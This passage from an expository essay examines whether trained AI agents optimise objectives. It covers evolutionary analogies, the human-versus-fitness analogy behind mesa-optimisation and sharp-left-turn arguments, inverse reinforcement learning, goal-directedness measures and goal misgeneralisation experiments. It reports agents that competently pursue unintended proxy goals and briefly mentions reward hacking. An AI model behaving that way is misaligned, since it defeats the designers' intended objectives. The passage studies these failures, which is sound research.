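For example, if μ² is 0.0001 and the step size falls from 0.010 to 0.009, the variance of the noise must be 0.0011. Stochastic gradient descent with this noise added is a faithful simulation of evolution by Grimmer's standard, and so are many methods that rescale the gradient. Adam does not meet the standard, because momentum can move the weights even where the gradient is zero, whereas a population on a flat fitness landscape can move only by drift. Grimmer's repaired version of Adam uses past gradients only to amplify the current one.

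This connection is stronger than a shared notation, but the model leaves out two of the main reasons mean fitness can fall. Its organisms are asexual, so there is no recombination, and Grimmer assumes that a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. A single training run also corresponds to only one lineage. Recovering the whole population would require running many lineages and weighting each by its accumulated fitness. An organism in this model is an entire network, so the result describes how networks change and leaves open whether a network's own choices maximise anything. Grimmer mentions Grafen's project in a footnote but doesn't attempt a version of the links.

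### Actions as competing types

Another approach treats the actions available to an agent as the competing types, and their probabilities as the types' shares of a population. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied a simple learning rule of this kind in 1997. Each action earns a payoff u between 0 and 1. After the agent takes an action, the rule moves that action's probability a fraction u of the way towards 1 and shrinks all the others by the same fraction. The expected change in the probability of action i is then

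pᵢ · (uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation, a standard model of competition between asexual types. Suppose that two equally likely actions pay 0.8 and 0.4. Choosing the better one raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and choosing the other lowers it to 0.3. The average is 0.6, and the formula also gives a rise of 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1.

Börgers and Sarin proved that when the steps are small, the learner stays close to the path of the replicator equation for any fixed length of time. In the long run it may move away from that path, because a learner that happens to choose the worse action many times in a row can get stuck choosing it.

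With fixed payoffs, the replicator equation raises the average payoff at a rate equal to the variance in payoffs. Fisher's theorem then gives the total change, and the average payoff is a Lyapunov function. But payoffs aren't fixed when an agent learns alongside others. Two learners that follow the replicator equation in the Prisoner's Dilemma tend towards mutual defection, so their payoffs fall if they start out mostly cooperating.

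Modern policy gradient methods differ slightly from this. A policy usually stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. Under the replicator equation, each score changes in proportion to uᵢ − ū. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies this by the action's current probability, so the score of a good but rare action rises slowly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, a 2020 paper by Daniel Hennes and colleagues, removes the extra factor. In the earlier example of a language model with three possible answers, an ordinary gradient step lowered the probability of the best answer from 10% to 9.7%, whereas a replicator step of the same size would have raised it to 12.4%.

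In a neural network, the same weights determine the probabilities of actions in many different situations. An update that makes a good action more likely in one situation can make a bad one more likely in another, so the replicator equation no longer describes each situation separately.

### Grafen's links for a policy

There seems to be no published version of Grafen's links for trained policies, so the one given here is only illustrative. Let J be the policy's expected reward. The advantage of an action in a given situation is the expected gain from taking that action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. "No scope for selection" could then mean that the exact gradient of J is zero, and "no potential for selection" that no action has a positive advantage in any situation.

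If the weights maximise expected reward J, the gradient of J must be zero, because otherwise a small step uphill would increase J. Training that follows the true gradient therefore leaves those weights unchanged, but many practical methods don't follow the true gradient.

The converse would be more useful, since it would let us infer from a zero gradient that the policy is the best possible. Unfortunately, it fails. Suppose that the left-hand end of the corridor now pays 0.5, while the green door at the right-hand end still pays 1. The policy with a single weight, which steps right with probability p, has an expected reward of

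J = p² + 0.5 · (1 − p)²

The slope is zero at p = 1/3, where J takes its lowest possible value, also 1/3. If p starts below 1/3, training makes the agent go left, and its expected reward approaches 0.5 instead of 1. This happens partly because the policy uses the same weight for every square. With separate weights and some episodes that start next to the door, the agent could learn that going right from there leads to more reward, and then that going right from the middle does too.

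The gradient can also be nearly zero far from any optimum. If the agent must step right 20 times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and it steps right half the time, its expected reward is about one in a million. The gradient with respect to its weight is about 0.00001, so training hardly changes the weight.

The most serious problem for working out what a trained system optimises is that the gradient is unaffected by what the policy would do in situations that never occur in training, because it weights each situation by how often the policy encounters it. If the green door is always on the right in training, the gradient can be zero whatever the policy would do with the door on the left.

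Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade, Jason Lee and Gaurav Mahajan identified a case where a form of the converse does hold, in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2021). The policy must have a separate score for every action in every state, and training must start some episodes in each state and use exact gradients. The slope of J with respect to the score of action a in state s is then

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a)

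where d(s) is the expected number of visits to the state, with later visits counting for less, π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and A(s, a) is its advantage. The first two factors are always positive. If every slope is zero, every advantage must therefore be zero, and no change of policy could improve the expected reward. The argument resembles Grafen's proof that everyone has the same fitness if there is no scope for selection.

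If some actions are better than others, though, the slopes don't reach zero at any finite setting of the scores. They get close to zero when the best actions have probabilities near 1, but also when a good action has a probability near 0. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent with small enough steps still approaches the highest possible expected reward. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), Gen Li and colleagues constructed a problem where exact gradient ascent takes extremely long to do so.

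Large networks don't meet these conditions. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, and there are far more possible texts than training could cover. The model also has to use the same weights for all of them. The table compares the premises behind the biological results with their counterparts in training.

| Premise in biology | Counterpart in training | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
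| A population of individuals | Many settings of the weights at once, or the actions that compete within a policy | Usually there is only one setting of the weights. Evolution strategies, which test many settings at once, are an exception |
| A set of feasible phenotypes | All the policies that the network could represent | Yes, but the gradient tests only small changes to the current policy |
| Unbiased transmission | Weights change only in response to the stated objective, apart from noise that averages out | Yes for plain gradient methods. Momentum breaks it, and so does weight decay, a constant pull towards zero |
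| Strategic equivalence | Two copies of the same policy face the same distribution of tasks and luck | Usually, within one stage of training |
| A stable environment | Tasks and rewards stay the same | Only with fixed tasks and a fixed reward. It fails in self-play, when engineers update the reward model, and often after training |

Grafen's links cover one generation at a time, so they don't need a stable environment, but a lasting optimum does. His condition of no potential for selection rules out every better feasible phenotype, however different from the current ones, whereas the gradient can be zero even when a very different policy would do better.

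Even a successful proof would show only that the network behaves as if it had an objective, and only in the situations that training covers. With training only in the original corridor, "go right" and "reach green" would fit its behaviour equally well. Distinguishing them would require training that also included corridors with the door on the left. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem depends on this kind of coverage.

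### Humans and fitness

The best-known evolutionary argument about trained systems is an analogy that doesn't depend on any theorem. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on more of their genes, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. A network trained on one objective might similarly pursue another.

Hubinger and colleagues use this analogy to explain their terms, with evolution as the base optimiser and humans as mesa-optimisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it to argue that training a system on an exact and simple objective doesn't by itself make the system pursue that objective. Nate Soares is most concerned with what happens as a system becomes more capable. In a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue from 2023, he points out that when humans became able to reason about genetic fitness,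 they invented condoms rather than starting to eat or have sex for the sake of fitness.

The analogy combines a claim about what people want with a claim about what they do. Grafen's view that organisms act as if maximising their fitness could have been true of early humans, even though none of them had heard of genes. Contraception is a problem for this as-if claim in modern conditions. That people don't reason about fitness suggests a separate point, that they never used it as their criterion for choosing what to do.

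A single real case, such as humans, is enough to show that selection by one criterion can produce capable agents with other goals. Predicting that AI systems will usually depart from their stated objectives, or depart from them drastically, requires a stronger analogy, because one has to show that training resembles evolution in whatever respects led humans to have other goals.

One objection is that fitness was never evolution's target. Suppose a gardener lets only the earliest-flowering plants set seed. Alleles for early flowering then have the highest fitness, but alleles for any other trait would have it if the gardener preferred that trait instead. It would be odd to say that the gardener is selecting for fitness, which only measures how strongly the gardener favours a trait. The traits that natural selection favours also change, for example from thick fur to thin fur when the climate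 warms. On this view, there was no single objective for humans to abandon, and they still largely have the desires that selection gave them, including the desires to have sex, have children and look after them. Since engineers can keep an AI system's training criterion constant, the system should be more likely to stick to it.

Defenders of the analogy reply that in the wild a trait spreads because it helps animals survive and breed, whereas the gardener chooses a trait and reproduction follows from that choice. Thick fur spreads in a cold climate because it helps animals survive and breed, and thin fur spreads for the same reason when the climate warms. Training can have a similar structure. In self-play, a tactic that works early may fail once the opponents adapt, but training rewards winning throughout.

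The objection fairly corrects loose talk about evolution's objective, especially since mean fitness can fall under selection, but it doesn't justify the optimistic conclusion about AI. The reward in the corridor never changed, and a policy that learned to go right still earned it every time. The persistence of old desires doesn't count against the analogy either, because the analogy is that the same desires now have different consequences.

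Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human values differ greatly from genetic fitness, but argues that this is no evidence about AI. In his account, selection slowly changes the genes that build a brain and its reward signals, and each brain then learns from scratch during its owner's lifetime. The reward signals don't measure genetic fitness. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. AI developers, by contrast, normally apply gradient descent directly to the network whose behaviour they care about.

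Pope also denies that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. A person born today learns from modern experiences, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two networks trained on different data. If he is right, the gap between human behaviour and fitness isn't an example of a trained system misbehaving in new conditions, and we can't use it to predict how far a network's goals will shift after training. But past selection produced the genes that build hunger and sexual desire, and it has had little time to adapt them to modern conditions. At the level of the genome, training followed by deployment still seems a reasonable description.

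Pope's argument is also compatible with the more modest use of the analogy, because human goals still differ from fitness, however the difference arose. But it weakens predictions about AI that rest on the human case alone. Evidence from neural networks would be a better basis for such predictions. He considers learning within a human lifetime a better comparison than evolution, though still not a very informative one.

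Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are a success by evolution's standards. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, Cannell would expect to find traces of earlier civilisations that had died out for this reason. He concedes that our survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because we wouldn't be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had died out in this way.

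A commenter on the post objects that selection favours genes that increase in relative frequency, not genes that increase in total number. A gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others will spread even if each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction and the species eventually goes extinct. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma spreads for the same reason. Cannell replies that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are a success by any reasonable one. That claim is hard to accept if the measure is relative frequency, since many people knowingly have fewer children than they could, which lowers their genes' share of the next generation.

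If Cannell's argument is right, agents can score very well by the criterion that produced them even if few of them aim at it. That would be encouraging for designers who care mainly about results, but it wouldn't show that humans optimise fitness in the stronger sense of choosing actions by that criterion. Selection also continues to act on humans. Another commenter points out that groups with few children will shrink relative to groups with many, so any inherited tendency to want more children should become more common. A network whose weights no longer change gets no such correction unless its developers train it again.

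## Can behaviour alone reveal which objective a policy optimises?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, by finding a reward that would make a given policy optimal. Solving it would let us identify a trained system's as-if objective without looking inside the system. But many rewards always fit the same policy, and they may imply different behaviour in a new situation.

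### Every policy is optimal for something

If the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, because all of them receive the same reward. A reward can also make one deterministic policy uniquely optimal by giving 1 for each action that policy would take and 0 for any other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses this reward in a proof discussed below. Like the quantity that every bottle cap maximises, such a reward is uninformative, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy.

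An informative reward has to be harder to find. It might have to be much shorter than a description of the policy. For example, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is very simple to express, as Orseau, McGill and Legg point out in *Agents and Devices* (2018). An observer can also name the reward before watching the agent, so that the agent could fail the test, or fit the reward to some situations and check it in others. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting the reward depend only on chosen features of the world, such as the agent's position, and not on its actions. This excludes a reward given simply for doing what the policy does.

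### Goals that no reward expresses

Every policy has a reward that fits it, but some goals have none. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask whether a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on what happened earlier, can express the task a designer wants an agent to learn. They consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the possible sequences of states and actions. For each type, they found examples that no Markov reward expresses.

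We can picture one example as an agent moving back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button. The designer wants the agent to press red in one room and blue in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then red and blue are both optimal choices in each room. But under a Markov reward, any combination of optimal choices is also optimal, so pressing red in both rooms must be optimal too, which the designer didn't want.

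Such cases are not rare, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one grew as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

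Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The hypothesis in their title, which comes from Richard Sutton, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected total reward. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a record of what the agent observed and did. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

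- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
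- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same event t to the start of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever A and B are.

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee that the preference has a utility function u. The last one makes it possible to split the utility into rewards for single steps:

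u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. The two-room task breaks this axiom. Pressing red in the first room makes blue better in the second, and pressing blue makes red better, so the earlier event can reverse a preference instead of only weakening it. Bowling and colleagues note that enlarging the state solves the problem. Here the state would have to include a record of the last button pressed.

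A limit on average resource use can break independence. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of battery a day on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels and uses 10 units, plan B delivers 10 and uses 11, and plan C delivers none and uses 9. Plan A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss decides each day between A and C, the robot averages 2.5 parcels and 9.5 units, while a coin toss between B and C averages 5 parcels and 10 units. Both gambles are within the limit, so the one that includes B is better because it delivers more.

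Designers who want to avoid these restrictions can use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that characterises it. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra freedom always violates at least one axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) advises anyone who writes a goal as a reward to ask whether the axioms suit that goal, since they exclude, for example, values that can't be compared.

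These limits apply to goals, not policies. The robot's policy is still optimal for some reward, such as a constant one, but no single reward reproduces the designer's ranking of all the plans. So an observer who fails to find a convincing reward for a policy can't conclude that the policy has no goal, because it may have one that violates an axiom.

### Many rewards fit the same policy

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a condition for a reward to make a policy optimal, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. The value of each state under the policy π is

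V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) · V(s′)

The policy is optimal if and only if, for every state s and every action a,

Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

In words, the agent can't expect to gain by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it.

All these inequalities are linear in R, so if two rewards satisfy them, their sum does too, as does any positive multiple of either. For a policy that always goes right in the training corridor, a reward for reaching the door and a reward for being far to the right both satisfy the inequalities, and so does any positively weighted sum of the two. Ng and Russell's method chooses the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is sensible, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show that the chosen reward is the one it optimises.

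Some rewards that fit the same policy look nothing like each other. Potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s), its potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose three states, A, B and a goal, form a chain, and the agent may step forward, step back or stay where it is until it reaches the goal. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for the step from B to the goal. Let the potentials be 0 for A, 5 for B and 0 for the goal. The shaped rewards for the two forward steps are then

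A to B: 0 + 0.9 · 5 − 0 = 4.5

B to goal: 1 + 0.9 · 0 − 5 = −4

The total from A is 4.5 + 0.9 · (−4) = 0.9, the same as under the original reward, although the new rewards might suggest that the agent wants to reach B and dislikes the goal. The agent gains nothing by going back to A to collect the 4.5 again, because stepping back from B to A now gives −5, and 4.5 + 0.9 · (−5) = 0. Staying at B forever gives −0.5 a step, which adds up to −5 with discounting, so going to the goal, which gives −4, is still better by 1.

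In any environment with the same discount factor, potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, because the potentials cancel along any path. Each potential is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it starts.

### What different kinds of evidence leave open

Evidence can take other forms, such as a person's choices between two recorded episodes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment. A noisily rational agent sometimes chooses a worse option, with a probability that falls as the option gets worse, according to an exact formula.

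| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| The exact total reward of every complete episode | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
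| Noisy choices between complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy choices between parts of episodes | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Noise in a person's choices can reveal more about their objective. Someone who always picks the better of two episodes reveals only a ranking, but if they sometimes pick the worse one, how often they do so also shows the size of the difference. In the formula with its noise parameter set to 1, a person picks an episode that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time. Getting this extra information requires knowing the exact form of the noise and seeing each choice many times, so it is less useful in practice than the theorem suggests.

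The remaining ambiguity about the reward often doesn't matter if we only need an optimal policy for the environment that the evidence came from, but it can matter a great deal in a different environment. Suppose an action leads to square X or square Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 10 for X and −8 for Y, so we can't distinguish them from the agent's choices. In a new environment where the action always leads to Y, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's consequences differ between the two environments, a reward that fits all the evidence from the old one can give that action any average reward in the new one. The result requires rewards that can depend on where the agent lands, not only on the state and action.

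### Watching the agent in several environments

If behaviour in one environment fits too many objectives, an observer can study behaviour in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who separate two sources of ambiguity. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes which behaviour is optimal, so no experiment can detect such a change, but it does no harm. An observer can remove the remaining ambiguity by seeing optimal behaviour under every possible rule for how actions change the state.

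Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that if an agent's randomness follows a known formula, its behaviour in just two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can be enough to determine its reward up to a constant.

The chain shows why a second discount factor helps. With γ at 0.9, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour. If γ drops to 0.5 and both rewards stay the same, an agent with the original reward still goes to the goal, because that is the only way to get any reward. An agent with the shaped reward gets 4.5 for moving to B. From there, going to the goal gives −4, while staying gives −0.5 a step, which totals −1 at the new discount. So the agent stays at B, and the two rewards no longer lead to the same behaviour.

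This method is hard to use on a trained network because the discount factor is part of the training procedure, and training again with a different one would produce a different policy. But investigators can put the same network into new environments, for example by moving the door in the corridor.

### When the agent may make mistakes

The results so far assume that the agent is optimal or that its mistakes follow a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner might produce that policy whatever the reward is.

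An agent that walks to the green door in every possible corridor may be maximising a reward for reaching green. It may also have the opposite reward and be minimising it, or it may have no goal and just follow the rule "walk towards green". All three descriptions imply the same behaviour everywhere, so testing the agent in more environments can't distinguish them.

We can't reliably identify the objective by choosing the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Adding a line that applies the planner to the reward turns any such program into a program for the policy, so the shortest description of planner and reward can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The rule-following description is the policy plus a few lines, so it is about as short as any description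 can be. The perverse description is almost as short as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

They also argue that the description we would accept for a human is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. That condition is hard to define precisely but seems reasonable.

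The choice between descriptions can matter even when they all make the same predictions about current behaviour. A machine that is supposed to help people has to distinguish what they want from what they get. For a trained network, the choice matters if the network changes. Suppose an agent reaches the green door in 95% of corridors and wanders off in the others. If the failures are planning errors, more time to plan should reduce them. If the agent has a preference for some other feature of those corridors, better planning could make it wander off more reliably.

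Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour can't supply. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which treats people's errors as random. But people's errors are often systematic, and under this assumption a repeated error looks like a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues instead built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferred them together with the preferences. Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known and then apply it where the reward is unknown. Humans seem to share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

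Good assumptions should be easier to find for neural networks than for people, because engineers can restart a network from the same state as often as they like, vary its planning time, and examine its weights. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who has only the complete policy, so it doesn't rule out learning more from a network's internals.

A wrong assumption about how an agent chooses can be worse than none. Suppose that an agent values a pear twice as much as an apple, but has a discount factor of 0.5 per step. It will take an apple now over a pear three steps later, because the delayed pear is worth only 2 · 0.5³ = 0.25 times as much to it as the apple. An observer who assumes that the agent doesn't discount will conclude that it prefers apples, and will wrongly predict that it would choose an apple when both are equally near. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of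 Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a very mild error in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

### How goal-directed is a policy?

Before looking for the right objective, an observer might ask whether it is worth describing the policy by an objective at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Two groups have turned this idea into a calculation.

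Orseau and colleagues describe a system either as a "device", which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which is a goal together with some tendency to make mistakes. The observer gives each kind of description a starting probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the observed behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

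They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device model, each move depended on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. In the agent model, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of "agent". It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because a device was even less likely to end up there. The odds strongly favoured "device" when the triangle ran in circles or turned at walls, although turning at walls could also be described as wanting to avoid them.

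The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method classified the triangle as a device if each agent could have only one goal, and as an agent if goals could change along the way. A system whose goal the observer has not considered may also look like a device.

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a continuous scale. For a given utility function U, they consider the policies that reach each possible level of expected utility and are otherwise as random as they can be. In a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · expected utility), where β measures how strongly the utility influences the choice. With several decisions, a similar formula also takes later choices into account. If n actions are available each time,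 the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)) ]

where π_β is the model policy and the average is over what π actually does. The formula measures how much better the utility function predicts the actions than guessing at random does. A policy that chooses at random scores zero, as does any policy whose actions can't affect the utility. Multiplying the utility by a positive number makes no difference, because β adjusts to compensate.

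In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because β can be negative. They mention that one could give this last mouse a negative score instead.

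A policy's MEG for an objective can also depend heavily on the test environment. Consider a policy that always steps right twice in the corridor. If the green door is always on the right, the policy scores 1.39, the maximum for two choices, for both "reach green" and "go to the right-hand end". If the agent can see the door and it is on the left in half the corridors, the policy still scores 1.39 for going right but only 0.14 for reaching green. The score for reaching green is above zero because the policy reaches the door half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random steps.

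MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the policy more random, its score for the true reward fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies did well. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the optimal policy's behaviour, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. The best-fitting objective was therefore too narrow, even though the policy was optimal and the observer had complete information about it.

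MEG also can't separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If an agent's actions affect a variable T only through another variable S, its MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T, provided the observer allows every possible utility function over each. An agent trying to bring about an outcome next week must therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow as towards that outcome. This lets an observer detect that the agent has a goal without waiting until next week, which MacDermott and colleagues see as an advantage, but it also makes the final goal harder to identify.

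A more basic limitation is that MEG depends on which variables the observer chooses. Given a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues don't think measuring a language model's MEG with respect to the text it produces would be very insightful. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is optimising, the score may be misleadingly low. Calculating MEG may also require too much computation in large environments.

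In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and his colleagues tested how well a model performs the separate parts of a task, then used the results to estimate how well it could perform the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. A model that falls short of this estimate is not fully pursuing the goal it was given. This helps to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from the policy alone without further assumptions. But the experimenters have to choose the goal, so the method can't discover one they haven't thought of.

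## What do agents pursue when the training situation changes?

Changing the environment can separate objectives that favoured the same behaviour in training, as with the green door in the corridor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first such experiments with deep reinforcement learning agents, many of which navigated competently towards the wrong place.

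Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the competent pursuit, in new situations, of an unintended goal that worked well in training. This can happen even if the reward function is exactly what the designers wanted. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent gets a high score by a route the designers didn't intend.

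### Competence has to survive the change

An agent that earns little reward after a change may simply not know how to act in the new situation. If moving the door makes the agent bump into walls at random, the experiment shows nothing about its goal.

Langosco and colleagues separated the two failures using a calculation by Orseau and colleagues that compares "agent" and "device" descriptions of a path. They tried it on hand-made paths on a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of "agent" was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's former position, and about 7% for one that wandered at random unless it met a memorised route. The calculation is intractable in large environments, so for their trained agents they relied on a plausible interpretation of the agents' behaviour.

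Small test environments can make an agent look more competent than it is. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 5 × 5 mazes, where even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. The paper therefore plots preferences and capabilities separately.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games, usually on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The layouts varied widely, but one feature of each game stayed the same throughout training.

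| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: get past obstacles and enemies to a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured shapes | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the yellow gem (89% of 102 trials) |
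| Keys and chests: collect keys and use them to open chests, which alone earn reward | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good way to open more chests. In the test levels, half of the keys were useless, but the agent sometimes even tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory instead of opening the remaining chests.

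The coin had some effect on the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agents reached the coin slightly more often than this, even when it had always been at the end of the level in training.

Agents were much less likely to run past the coin in the test when its position varied randomly in just 2% of training levels, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level also collected coins placed anywhere else. In the cheese maze, though, agents kept relying on location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region in training.

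In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's policy with the critic, which helps train the policy by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so we can't simply infer a policy's objective from the value estimates that helped train it.

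### How many unusual levels are enough?

If the green door is on the left in 1% of training corridors, a policy that always goes right still earns 99% of the possible reward. Training normally stops a little short of the best possible policy. If it stops within one percentage point of the maximum reward, the result can be a policy that always goes right.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalise this as a theorem. The total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once the average reward is within ε of the optimum. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing a proxy goal (here, going right) can reduce reward. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore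 end with such a policy. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this, which depends on what the network learns most easily.

They also measured the threshold in three grid-world games, varying the share of unusual levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. These results, and the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, suggest that no single percentage is safe for every task.

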